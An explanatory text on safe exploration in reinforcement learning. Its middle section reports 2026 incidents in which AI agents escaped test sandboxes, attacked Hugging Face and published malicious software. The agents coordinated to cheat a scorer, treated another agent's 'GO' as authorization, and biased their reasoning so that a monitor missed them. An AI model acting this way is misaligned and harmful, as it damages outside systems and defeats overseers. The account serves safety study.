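Yang and colleagues ask how far safe exploration can go when an agent knows the constraint but not the dynamics. They define a feasible zone as a set of state-action pairs from which the agent can stay safe forever, whichever of the next states allowed by its model occurs. A more precise model permits a larger zone, where the agent can collect more data to refine the model further.

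They prove that this process needs a continuity assumption. Once the zone is as large as the current model permits, it can grow only if the model becomes more precise outside the zone, but all the agent's new data come from inside. To link the two, they assume the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, so that similar actions in similar states lead to similar next states.

Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration, starts with a list of possible next states for each state and action. It computes the largest feasible zone, tries everything in it, and replaces the lists there with the next states it observed. Outside the zone, it deletes any next state that would require the dynamics to change faster than the assumed limit. It repeats these steps until neither the zone nor the lists change, a point that Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium.

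The algorithm committed no violations in tests on three small simulated tasks, each divided into a grid. It found all of the true feasible zone for an object pushed along a line, 96% for a steered vehicle avoiding an obstacle, and 52% for a pendulum. The pendulum result may reflect a real limit on safe exploration or the algorithm's method of deleting next states, which is approximate because an exact one would take too long to compute.

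The size of the zone depended heavily on the assumed limit. For the object on a line, the true value of L is 1.73:

| Assumed limit L | Rounds until the zone stopped growing | Share of the true feasible zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

An overestimate of about 16% is enough to stop exploration almost completely. On the continuous platform, a high limit only slowed the delivery robot, but on a grid it can stop the robot entirely. If the robot can move only in steps of 0.1 and assumes L = 10, it can certify x = 0.1 from its first reading. There it measures a margin of 0.9, which covers a distance of only 0.09, so it can't certify the next cell and stops. With L = 2, it would reach x = 0.9.

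Yang and colleagues recommend starting with an overestimate of L and lowering it until the agent can explore a reasonable area, but never below the true value. The agent doesn't know the true value, though, and being able to explore doesn't show that L is still high enough. They also suggest estimating L from existing data by extrapolating from the steepest changes observed. This helps only if the data include places where the dynamics change about as fast as they do near the hazard.

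### When the extrapolation is wrong

A dynamics model can be wrong and still keep the agent safe. Yang and colleagues note that the agent needs only a model whose worst prediction is at least as bad as what really happens. If the delivery robot allows for a deceleration of 0.8 when its brakes achieve 1, it stops early and leaves some floor unused. The dangerous error is overconfidence. Suppose the robot has concluded from many tests that its deceleration is at least 0.95, but the floor near the edge is worn smooth and allows only 0.7. From 2 metres per second, it plans to stop in 2.1 metres but needs nearly 2.9. Worst-case planning doesn't prevent this fall, because the true dynamics aren't among the models the robot considers plausible.

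Abrupt hazards violate the Lipschitz condition. The Mars rover infers the height of the ground ahead from the heights it has measured, which works for slopes but not for a narrow crack in level ground. The ground can drop over almost no distance at the edge of a crack, so an L high enough to allow for cracks would leave the rover unable to certify anything beyond the spot where it stands.

Some harm is unrelated to anything the robot measures. The metal plate over the shaft might stay firm and level until it bears the robot's full weight, so the sag sensor would show a large margin until the robot fell. Or a heater by the shelves might spoil medicine in the parcels. The robot could then predict its own motion perfectly, keep well away from the edge and still ruin every delivery. A thermometer would provide a margin to measure, but the engineers would add one only if they had already realised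 that heat could do harm.

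## Letting the harm happen elsewhere in simulators, sandboxes and records

An agent can learn from harm without suffering it if the harm happens where it doesn't matter, such as in a simulator, or has already happened to someone else and been recorded. Engineers know that heat spoils medicine because some medicine has already spoiled. Similarly, a record of another robot falling through a metal plate could help the delivery robot tell the shaft world from the conveyor world before it is harmed. But the record is useful only if the two plates are alike in whatever makes a plate dangerous, and the robot can't check that without driving onto its own plate.

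### A guide that has already made the mistakes

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train two agents. The first, the guide, learns in a laboratory or simulator, where it may break the safety limit. It receives a safety signal but no task rewards, because nobody has chosen the real task yet. The second, the student, then learns the real task with the guide's help, in a place where it must stay within the limit.

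A guide trained only to avoid harm could do so by standing still, so the training also rewards it for moving far in each step and varying its actions. Without the reward for distance, the guide was still safe but covered less ground, and its students took longer to reach high rewards.

For each state s of the real task, let Ξ(s) be the matching state in the training environment. A policy that is safe in training is also safe in the real task under three conditions. Both environments must offer the same actions. The cost limit in training, d_train, must be no higher than the real limit, d_real. And the matching must preserve everything that affects cost, so that real states with the same match have the same expected cost after the same action. Then

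Q_real(s, a) = Q_train(Ξ(s), a) ≤ d_train ≤ d_real

The proof is short because the last condition assumes nearly everything the proof needs. A simulator for the delivery robot can leave out the addresses on the parcels. But if it leaves out water on the floor, a wet state and a dry one match the same simulator state despite having different costs, and the theorem no longer applies.

The student earns a bonus for actions that the guide would probably choose, and the bonus grows when the student's costs are too high. In the more successful of two versions, the student chooses the actions at the start of each episode. As soon as it incurs a cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends.

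In three simulated navigation tasks, each repeated ten times, only two methods kept the average cost within the limit throughout training: this version of the guide and student, and a method that relied on an expert policy already trained on the target task. Two standard algorithms that learned from scratch exceeded the limit early on, and they never got within it in the hardest task, which had eight hazards in new places every episode. The same algorithms were still unsafe after the reward changed, even when they had first practised safe exploration.

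The guide steps in only after the student first incurs a cost. That works when the first mistake is minor, such as bumping into a vase, but not when it is severe, such as falling off a platform. The results also leave out the guide's own violations, which is fair if they happened in a simulator, where they harmed nobody. But both halves of the experiment ran in the same simulation software, so it tested whether safety carries over to a new task, not to the real world. Yang, Simão and colleagues accept that the guide may not provide useful safety information if the costs or the dynamics change.

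### Carrying over a detector

In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) carry over a detector that recognizes when a collision may be near, rather than a whole policy. An agent first moves around a 10 by 10 grid with a moving obstacle for 4,000 episodes, exploring at random much of the time. After each collision, the program labels the states up to two steps earlier as dangerous. The detector, a classifier, then learns to recognize such states from the agent's direction, the obstacle's direction and the distance between the two. These inputs mean the same thing on any grid, whereas a detector trained on coordinates would only have learned where the first grid was dangerous.

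The agent then learned new tasks on three 15 by 15 grids. Whenever the detector raised an alarm, a hand-written rule took over, moved the agent out of the obstacle's path and made it wait there. The published collision rates correspond to these averages over 2,000 episodes:

| Learning algorithm | Grid | Collisions without the detector | Collisions with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 574 | 124 |
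| Q-learning | 2 | 296 | 64 |
| Q-learning | 3 | 258 | 96 |
| SARSA | 1 | 340 | 22 |
| SARSA | 2 | 202 | 18 |
| SARSA | 3 | 184 | 54 |

Collisions fell by 63% to 94%, and the agent also reached its goal more often. The comparison isn't quite even, because the hand-written rule could make the agent wait, which the learner couldn't otherwise do. The figures also exclude collisions during the first 4,000 episodes, which supplied the detector's examples.

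The remaining collisions are unsurprising because the detector made errors. With Q-learning, its F1 score, which combines missed dangers and false alarms, was 0.83. If the two kinds of error were equally common, it missed about one dangerous state in six. Its short range would also be a problem for a heavier machine. The delivery robot needs 2 seconds to stop from 2 metres per second. If it chooses an action every tenth of a second, stopping takes twenty steps, so a warning two steps before the edge would come far too late.

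### When the simulator is wrong

Suppose the engineers train the delivery robot in a simulator whose brakes work instantly, while the real brakes take a quarter of a second to respond. After thousands of harmless falls, the robot learns that at 2 metres per second it can start braking 2.2 metres from the edge, because it needs only 2 metres to stop. On the real platform it rolls half a metre before the brakes respond, so it needs 2.5 metres and goes over. More practice in the simulator wouldn't have helped. If late braking saves time and earns more reward, training pushes the robot towards the limit of what the simulator permits, where a small error is enough to cause a fall.

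Small errors also add up over a long run. Suppose that at each step the simulator gives any set of next states a probability within ε of the true one. It is then possible to pair a simulated run with a real one so that, as long as they have matched so far, they match at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. Over T steps they match throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ, so

chance of a real fall ≤ chance of a simulated fall + 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

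With ε = 0.1% and 300 steps, the added risk is 26%, so a policy that never falls in the simulator could fall in about one in four real runs. The true figure is probably much lower because most errors don't cause falls, but the engineers can't rely on that unless they know what the errors are. To keep the added risk to 1% using this bound alone, they would need an ε of about 0.003%.

Engineers can allow for the simulator errors they have thought of. If they vary the simulated delay between zero and half a second, the robot can learn to brake early enough for the longest delay. But if the real metal plate covers a shaft and the simulated one doesn't, the robot can learn in simulation that driving over the plate is safe. Yang (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, notes that many real problems have no simulator that is accurate enough.

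### Learning from recorded violations

Records of real violations avoid some of these errors, because the world itself supplied the consequences. An early method of this kind, which Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, tested in simulation and on a surgical research robot, starts by training a neural network on such records. The network estimates the risk of an action as the discounted probability that a violation will follow:

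Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the current state is already a violation and 0 otherwise, so a violation that is sure to happen n steps ahead counts as a risk of γⁿ. If the risk of a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy trained to reduce risk chooses the action instead. In one navigation task, γ was 0.8 and the threshold was 0.3, so a collision sure to happen in five steps would trigger recovery (risk 0.33), but one six steps ahead would not (risk 0.26).

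The violations in these records were deliberate. For navigation, the experimenters placed the agent at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In a task that required lifting one block without toppling others, they added random noise to the gripper's movements near the blocks, which produced 363 violating states in 20,000 steps. For the surgical robot, which had to steer around 3D-printed obstacles, they recorded 649 violating states in 6,000 steps.

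On the block task, the method performed much worse without this training. Freezing the network and the recovery policy after training reduced performance far less, so most of the benefit came from the records. As few as 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. If violations were as common in those steps as in the full set, they included only about 18 violations.

In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, and on the real robot it was three times as high. Most of the competing methods trained on the same records, so this advantage mainly reflects the separate recovery policy. Recovery RL still didn't prevent every violation. In the mazes and the basic block task, the recovery policy was usually already in control when a violation happened, so the network had detected the danger but the agent couldn't escape. On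 the real robot, the recovery policy wasn't in control for any of the violations, which suggests that the network failed to detect the danger.

### Why records of rare harm are thin

Experimenters can cause violations on purpose when the only damage is a toppled block. Engineers would not push delivery robots off a platform to collect data, so they would have to wait for accidents. If a robot takes one step per second and falls once in a million steps, recording 363 falls would take more than eleven years of continuous driving, and the company would have to replace the robot after each fall.

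A small number of accidents can also be hard to interpret. Suppose a fleet has recorded nine falls from a wet edge and one through a floor plate. A network can't learn from the single fall through the plate whether the plate, the weight of the parcels or a worn wheel caused it. A network that always predicted "safe" would still be right at almost every recorded step.

Good safety practice makes unsafe examples even rarer in the records, because careful operators rarely let a robot do anything dangerous. The learner in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* has no unsafe examples to learn from. Near misses are more common than accidents and could fill some of the gap. But a near miss is often logged with a cost of zero, so the agent learns nothing from it unless someone recognizes and labels it.

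### Harm that someone has described

A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, has learned about harms from descriptions without causing or encountering them, like the reader of the tiger book in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The delivery robot's designers could learn from such a model that loose metal plates on loading platforms sometimes cover pits. If the text suggested that one plate in fifty covered a pit, the probability of the shaft world would be 2%. That is above the 0.99% at which trying the plate stops being worthwhile, so the robot should stay off the plate.

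This knowledge is about plates in general, and the robot's plate may differ from the ones people wrote about. A model may also predict the harm correctly and act anyway. Developers can find out what a model will do only by letting it act, usually in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions away from real systems. In 2026, several sandboxes failed to do this.

### Sandboxes that leaked

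OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full ability to find and exploit security flaws. The test sandboxes were meant to be cut off from the internet, but agents could obtain software packages through a shared internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service and reached the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own network on July 19 and connected it to the Hugging Face breach the next day.

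The agents were looking for ways to pass their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on an unauthorized message board. Three investigators from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior, and they describe it in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox. The agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. OpenAI reports that this gained them nothing because its scorer didn't contain the check they were trying to defeat.

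Testing a model for dangerous abilities raises the circular problem in a new form. The sandbox must be secure enough to contain the model, but how secure that is depends on the abilities the test is meant to uncover. OpenAI therefore had to decide how secure to make its sandbox before it had the test results.

The incidents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a simpler cause. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but configuration mistakes in test environments built by an outside partner gave them access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it.

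### Warnings before the breach

Both companies could have seen the danger in records they already had. OpenAI reports that one of its teams saw disallowed internet access and messages between agents in late May, more than six weeks before the breach. Responders traced a June 27 alert from a monitoring tool to the same kind of security test, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. In early July, after the agents caused an outage of the package service, OpenAI took it offline, repaired the known flaws and resumed testing on July 7. The agents regained internet access a day later.

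The repairs dealt with the particular routes the agents had used. The more general lesson, that agents were cooperating to get out, did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on these signs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the outside investigators' review to events between July 7 and 13, so they weren't asked to examine the signs.

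Anthropic's stored transcripts contained unread evidence of incidents. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest incident then known dated from April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching only after OpenAI's disclosure. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that also involved internet access, and a fourth incident, from January, was discovered in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

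METR has since called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst of them, preferably with independent researchers. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. Even a full log would overrepresent the kinds of misbehavior that someone had thought to search for.

### What the agents foresaw

The incidents also suggest that many language models can recognize harm before acting. One OpenAI agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorized, then added, "Could be risky. Yet goal solution." Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorization and paused, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as permission and continued. Other agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part. These agents did not need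 to break into a company to learn that doing so was wrong, but only some of them held back because of it.

In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic read the models' written reasoning and also ran experiments. It restarted the recorded runs at chosen points, changed the evidence the model saw and checked whether the model's actions changed.

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as readily as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the rest of the run were much more likely to judge it real. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards an answer that let it carry on.

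Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorized the attack. A third model, which was unreleased, spent a long time checking whether it had reached the real internet and decided the internet was a replica. It later realized its mistake and stopped, but that may have been luck, because it continued in most of the reruns.

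Anthropic at first accepted the models' statements that they thought they were in a simulation, but now says it should not have relied on those statements to make such strong claims about what the models believed. This matters for safe exploration because better evidence about where it is would help a model that honestly mistakes the real world for a simulation, but not one that reasons its way past good evidence.

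### Tests in imitation environments

Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to compare newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

This makes the 30% hard to interpret. Suppose a model does harm in 30% of the runs in which it judges that it is in a simulation, and in no others. If it recognizes every test as a simulation, the tests show a rate of 30%. Its rate in the real world depends on how often it mistakes reality for a simulation. If that happens one time in ten, the rate is 3%, and if it never happens, the rate is zero. Tests could also make a model look safer than it is, if it behaves well whenever it suspects a test. More realistic tests reduce both problems,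 but realism can require real connections, which are what allowed the harm to get out.

Emulated tools reduce that danger. When the model issues a command, a second language model writes the reply that a computer or website might have given. The tested model can try to break into a company without its commands reaching a real one. But the second model generates the consequences, so the test can be only as accurate as that model's predictions of how real systems respond. If it fails to predict that a command would erase a database, its reply may show no damage.

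Anthropic used such a setup to study how training affects recklessness. Researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated to earn rewards. When given emulated tools, the resulting model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models did anything as severe.

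An agent that practices where harm doesn't count can therefore learn the wrong lesson. Yang, Simão and colleagues' guide was penalized for every unsafe interaction, so it learned to avoid them. If an environment instead rewards an agent for getting round its limits, without penalizing it, the agent learns to do that and may continue where the harm is real. OpenAI found signs of this in its own training data. During a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the breach, agents increasingly probed the limits of their tools and systems, and training rewarded some of this behavior.

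### Containing the next test

After the incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers to run security tests without internet access by default and to check the configuration before each test. Testers should first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that every task has a solution, since agents given an impossible task tend to look for a solution elsewhere. Finally, the model's instructions should forbid internet access instead of stating that there is none. A prohibition still applies if the model finds that it has access, while a false statement gives it a reason to doubt that anything around it is real.

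OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in training and tests that involve tools. The requirement applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Such monitors can fail when the reasoning is misleading. Anthropic found that a similar monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

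OpenAI had left its ordinary safeguards out of its tests. In a test it built afterwards, adding the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI had removed the safeguards to measure what the models could do without them, and a test with every safeguard in place can't measure that.

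On August 26, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It was first training and testing on a smaller scale to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models would behave as intended. This too lets mistakes happen where they do less damage, but it works only if the larger run doesn't produce dangerous behavior that the smaller ones lacked.

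## Learning from people who block, demonstrate and judge

An agent can learn that an action is harmful without the harm happening anywhere, even in a sandbox, if a person already knows enough about the danger to see it coming. An engineer who watches the delivery robot roll towards the edge can stop it and record that it was about to fall. She can also drive the robot herself and let it learn from the routes she avoids, or watch a computer-generated video of the robot near the edge and label the video as dangerous.

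### Stopping an action before it happens

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple form of blocking called action pruning. In its example, an agent moves around a grid where reaching the goal earns 1 point and stepping into lava loses 200. When the agent tries to step into lava, a person blocks the move, and the agent stays where it is and receives a penalty of at least 200. Nobody tells the agent about the person, so it learns only that the move brings a large penalty and leaves it on the same square.

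A program stores each move the person blocks and blocks it automatically from then on. On a small grid, the person can stop watching after the agent has tried every dangerous move once. Castellano and colleagues' agent also drops an action after one bad experience, but it has to experience the damage first.

The person can work from approximate values. Suppose her estimate of every action's value is within β of the true value, and she blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the best estimate. Abel and colleagues show that she never blocks the best action, and that no action she allows is more than 4β worse than the best. With β = 10 and a best estimate of 100, she allows an action that she values at 80. At worst, that action is worth 70 and the best one 110, a difference of 40. The 4β limit applies to a single action, with the agent acting perfectly afterwards. An agent that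 makes a similar mistake at every step can lose much more over a whole run.

If a fall loses 10,000 points, this rule blocks every fall, but only as long as the person's estimates are nearly right for falls too. An engineer who thinks the metal plate starts a conveyor when it covers a shaft is wrong by far more than 10 points.

### Handing over to a classifier

A list of blocked moves works on a small grid but not in a video game, where the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. *Trial without Error* therefore trains a classifier to generalize from a person's decisions:

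1. A new agent starts playing a slowed-down Atari game while a person watches every frame for about four hours. When the agent chooses a catastrophic action, the person blocks it, a safe action takes its place, and the agent receives a penalty. A program records each state and action, and whether the person blocked it.
2. The researchers pause the game and train a neural network to predict the person's decisions. They set its threshold low enough to try to catch every catastrophe, at the cost of some false alarms.
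3. The network takes over as the blocker. The game runs at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours, and the network keeps watching throughout.

The researchers chose an outcome in each Atari game to treat as a catastrophe, since the games contain no real ones. Without a blocker, the agent caused more than 10,000 of these catastrophes in each game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
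|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

In Road Runner, the agent went from dying about once every 200 frames to about once every 10,000, but that rate would still be too high for a robot that could not survive a single fall.

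The researchers chose catastrophes that a player could avoid at the last moment, so the person supervising needed no skill at the game. The delivery robot is harder to supervise. At 2 metres per second, it needs 2 metres to stop. If the engineer takes 0.8 seconds to react, the average time the person took to process an observation in Pong, the robot travels another 1.6 metres. She therefore has to notice the danger while the robot is still at least 3.6 metres from the edge.

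### Agents that find the classifier's mistakes

An early classifier for Road Runner seemed to work for most of training, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no blocker. The agent could earn more points by dying and repeating part of the first level, and it had found a way to die that the classifier didn't recognize.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames. After they retrained the classifier, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A few wrong labels had mattered a great deal because the agent kept trying new behavior and repeated whatever earned more reward, so any rewarding catastrophe that the classifier missed was likely to become more common.

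A classifier's accuracy on old data is a poor guide to how well it will work later if an agent exploits its mistakes. Even without such an agent, a small test provides limited evidence. A classifier that misses 2.5% of catastrophes has about a 5% chance of recognizing 120 in a row.

The Pong classifier was more reliable, probably because the forbidden zone was simple. It blocked every catastrophe by several other agents, including one that had earned rewards for entering the zone.

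### Penalties without a blocker

The researchers also tested whether the agent still needed the blocker once it had learned about the penalties. A person blocked catastrophes at first, but afterwards the agent only received penalties for them. In Pong and Road Runner, each penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode. The agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one with no oversight, but it never stopped causing them.

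To find out why, the researchers counted how often an agent with a blocker still tried to enter the forbidden zone in Pong:

| How the agent chose its actions | Attempts per 1,000 episodes while still learning | Attempts with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| With some randomness | 12 | 3 |
| Always the action it rated highest | 79 | 0 |

Removing the randomness made the attempts rarer only when the researchers also switched learning off, which points to the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues had described. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. A permanent blocker protects against this because it doesn't depend on what the agent remembers.

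### How much labour blocking takes

*Trial without Error* estimates the time a person must spend watching as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the classifier needs as examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. That comes to 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

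Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, collecting the same 120 examples to teach a classifier one very simple rule would have taken 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days of continuous watching, or more than 330 eight-hour working days.

This creates a second circular problem, because an agent that rarely attempts anything dangerous produces few examples, which makes it hard to train a classifier to stop it when it does. The person can't leave even a careful agent unsupervised, because it may forget what it has learned or meet something new.

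Rare situations make the problem worse. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. The researchers estimate that a person would have to watch it for at least a year.

One suggestion is to use an agent that deliberately seeks out danger while a person blocks it. This would provide examples faster, but the person would have to be extremely reliable. If she misses one attempt in a hundred, there is a 70% chance that at least one of 120 attempts gets through. Another suggestion is to call the person only when the agent approaches danger or an unfamiliar area, but this requires a way to recognize when to call her.

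Automated monitors, like those OpenAI now requires for its most capable models, reduce the hours people spend watching. But to test whether a monitor misses anything, its developers still need examples of the behavior it is meant to catch.

### Inferring a rule from what people avoid

People also reveal what they think is dangerous by giving up something they want. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two routes, each over a bridge, with a lion on the shorter route's bridge. The lion is missing from the simulator, so an agent trained there takes the shorter route and would be eaten in the real world. But if the agent sees an expert take the longer route, it can infer that something is wrong with the shorter one, even if it never learns what.

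Inverse constraint learning turns this idea into an algorithm. It assumes that the experts' goal is known and looks for the rules that best explain why they didn't pursue it more directly. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model people as usually choosing better routes, but not always. In this model, the probability of a route ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

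P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted routes. Forbidding a route removes its term from Z, which makes the remaining routes more likely.

Suppose human porters carry parcels from the lift to the shelves and lose one point of reward for each minute they take. The shortest route crosses the metal plate, but on all ten trips the porters walk along the wall.

| Route | Minutes | Expected share of trips if everything is allowed | Expected share if the plate is forbidden | Trips observed |
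|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the plate | 1 | 67% | 0% | 0 |
| Along the wall | 2 | 24% | 73% | 10 |
| Around the outside | 3 | 9% | 27% | 0 |

If everything is allowed, the chance that all ten trips follow the wall is less than one in a million. If the plate is forbidden, the chance is about 4.4%, roughly 57,000 times higher. The robot can therefore infer that it should stay off the plate, even though nobody has fallen through it or told the robot about it.

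But the same reasoning counts against the outer route. If that route is forbidden, the one along the wall is the only one left, and the observed trips become certain. As Scobee and Sastry point out, an algorithm that is allowed to forbid anything will always fit the data best by forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated.

Their own algorithm adds one rule at a time and stops when the next rule would improve the fit by less than a threshold, usually 0.1. In this example, the improvement is the rise in the natural logarithm of the average probability per trip. Forbidding the plate improves the fit by 1.09. Forbidding the outer route improves it by another 0.31, so the algorithm would also forbid that route, even though it is safe. If a porter had taken the outer route even once, the algorithm could not have forbidden it.

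Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm had first learned how people crossed the same space when it was empty. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but also forbade three empty places. In simulated tests, more demonstrations led to fewer false rules. However, the simulated demonstrators chose their routes exactly as the algorithm assumed, which real people may not do.

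### Mistaking a habit for a prohibition

The porters may avoid the plate because it is dangerous, because it only makes an unpleasant noise, or because their first supervisor showed them the wall route and they never tried another. The ten trips would look the same in each case. Recording a hundred trips would make the algorithm more confident without showing which explanation is right.

This mistake slows the robot down but doesn't endanger it. The algorithm can also make more serious mistakes, because it learns about a danger only if people would otherwise have gone there. In one of the simulated tests, it didn't detect a ban on moving diagonally away from the goal, because nobody would have wanted to move that way anyway. If the plate lay far from every useful route, the porters' trips would provide almost no evidence about whether it was safe. A robot with a different task, such as cleaning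 the whole platform, could then drive onto the plate.

The demonstrators may also be safe where the robot isn't. If the plate holds a porter but tips under a heavier robot, the porters may cross it every day. The algorithm can never forbid something that appears in a demonstration, so it would learn that the plate is permitted. For the same reason, it can't learn a real rule that one of the demonstrators broke.

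Demonstrations of several tasks can correct some of the false rules a learner would infer from one task. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) warn in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that constraint learning typically forbids everything the expert didn't do, so they combine demonstrations of different tasks that share the same safety rules. If the porters sometimes deliver to shelves on the outside of the platform, their trips show that the outer route is allowed. If they avoid the plate in every task, the reason is less likely to be a habit specific to one task, though it could still be a general habit.

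Anwar and colleagues tested whether rules learned with one robot remain useful for others. A simulated four-legged robot learned from an expert not to go too far backwards. The researchers then gave the rule to a simpler robot with a different task and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Both performed about as well as an expert. Two simpler methods also prevented violations, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots that ignored the rules. The forbidden area was the same for every robot, which wouldn't be true of a plate that can hold only some robots.

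### Finding the better routes that people declined

An algorithm can infer a rule from a reward that an expert gave up only if it has evidence that the reward was available. Anwar and colleagues get this evidence by training an agent to earn as much reward as it can under the rules inferred so far. A neural network then compares the agent's behavior with the expert's and forbids more of what only the agent does. These two steps repeat until the agent behaves like the expert.

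At first, the network has learned no rules, so the agent does whatever earns the most reward. This is harmless in a simulator, but on the real platform the robot would have to drive onto the plate to learn that the porters avoid it.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, point out that even methods that learn only from recordings have needed data from policies that might break the rules. Their method uses only safe demonstrations by experts. It learns from them how the system responds to actions, then uses this model to simulate small changes to the demonstrations that would have earned more reward. Since the experts chose not to make these changes, the method treats them as examples of forbidden behavior.

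It combines these examples with a condition from the mathematics of optimization. Let c(s, a) be at most zero when an action is allowed, and let λ measure how much the expert could gain if the rule were slightly looser. For the best permitted behavior,

λ · c(s, a) = 0

so λ can be above zero only where the expert is exactly at the limit. Suppose porters would save time by walking closer to the edge, but always stay half a metre away. This suggests that the limit is at half a metre. Where they have nothing to gain by moving closer, their path doesn't show where the limit is.

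Zhang and colleagues report that, in simulated robot-control tasks, their method recovered the rules better and led to safer behavior than earlier methods based on recordings. The method doesn't need unsafe data, but it can still mistake a habit for a safety rule. If porters stay half a metre from the edge only because someone once painted a line there, the method will infer a limit. It also relies on the learned model to predict what would have happened if the experts had acted differently.

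Existing methods for learning constraints may need many demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the number by actively gathering informative ones, and it doesn't require anyone to demonstrate a violation. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) infers a constraint from demonstrations and uses it to train a barrier function. This could help when users can't mark the unsafe states themselves, as Luo and Ma's method requires.

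### Asking about behavior that never happened

An engineer can avoid some of this guesswork by asking people directly about behavior they haven't demonstrated. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduce a method called ReQueST, which asks about imagined behavior before the agent acts:

1. A generative model learns from recorded behavior what the environment looks like and how it responds to actions.
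2. The program uses this model to create imaginary sequences of behavior, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
3. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels. The program uses their predictions to choose what to ask next.
4. When the person is satisfied with the predictions, the agent starts to act in the real environment, using the models to plan.

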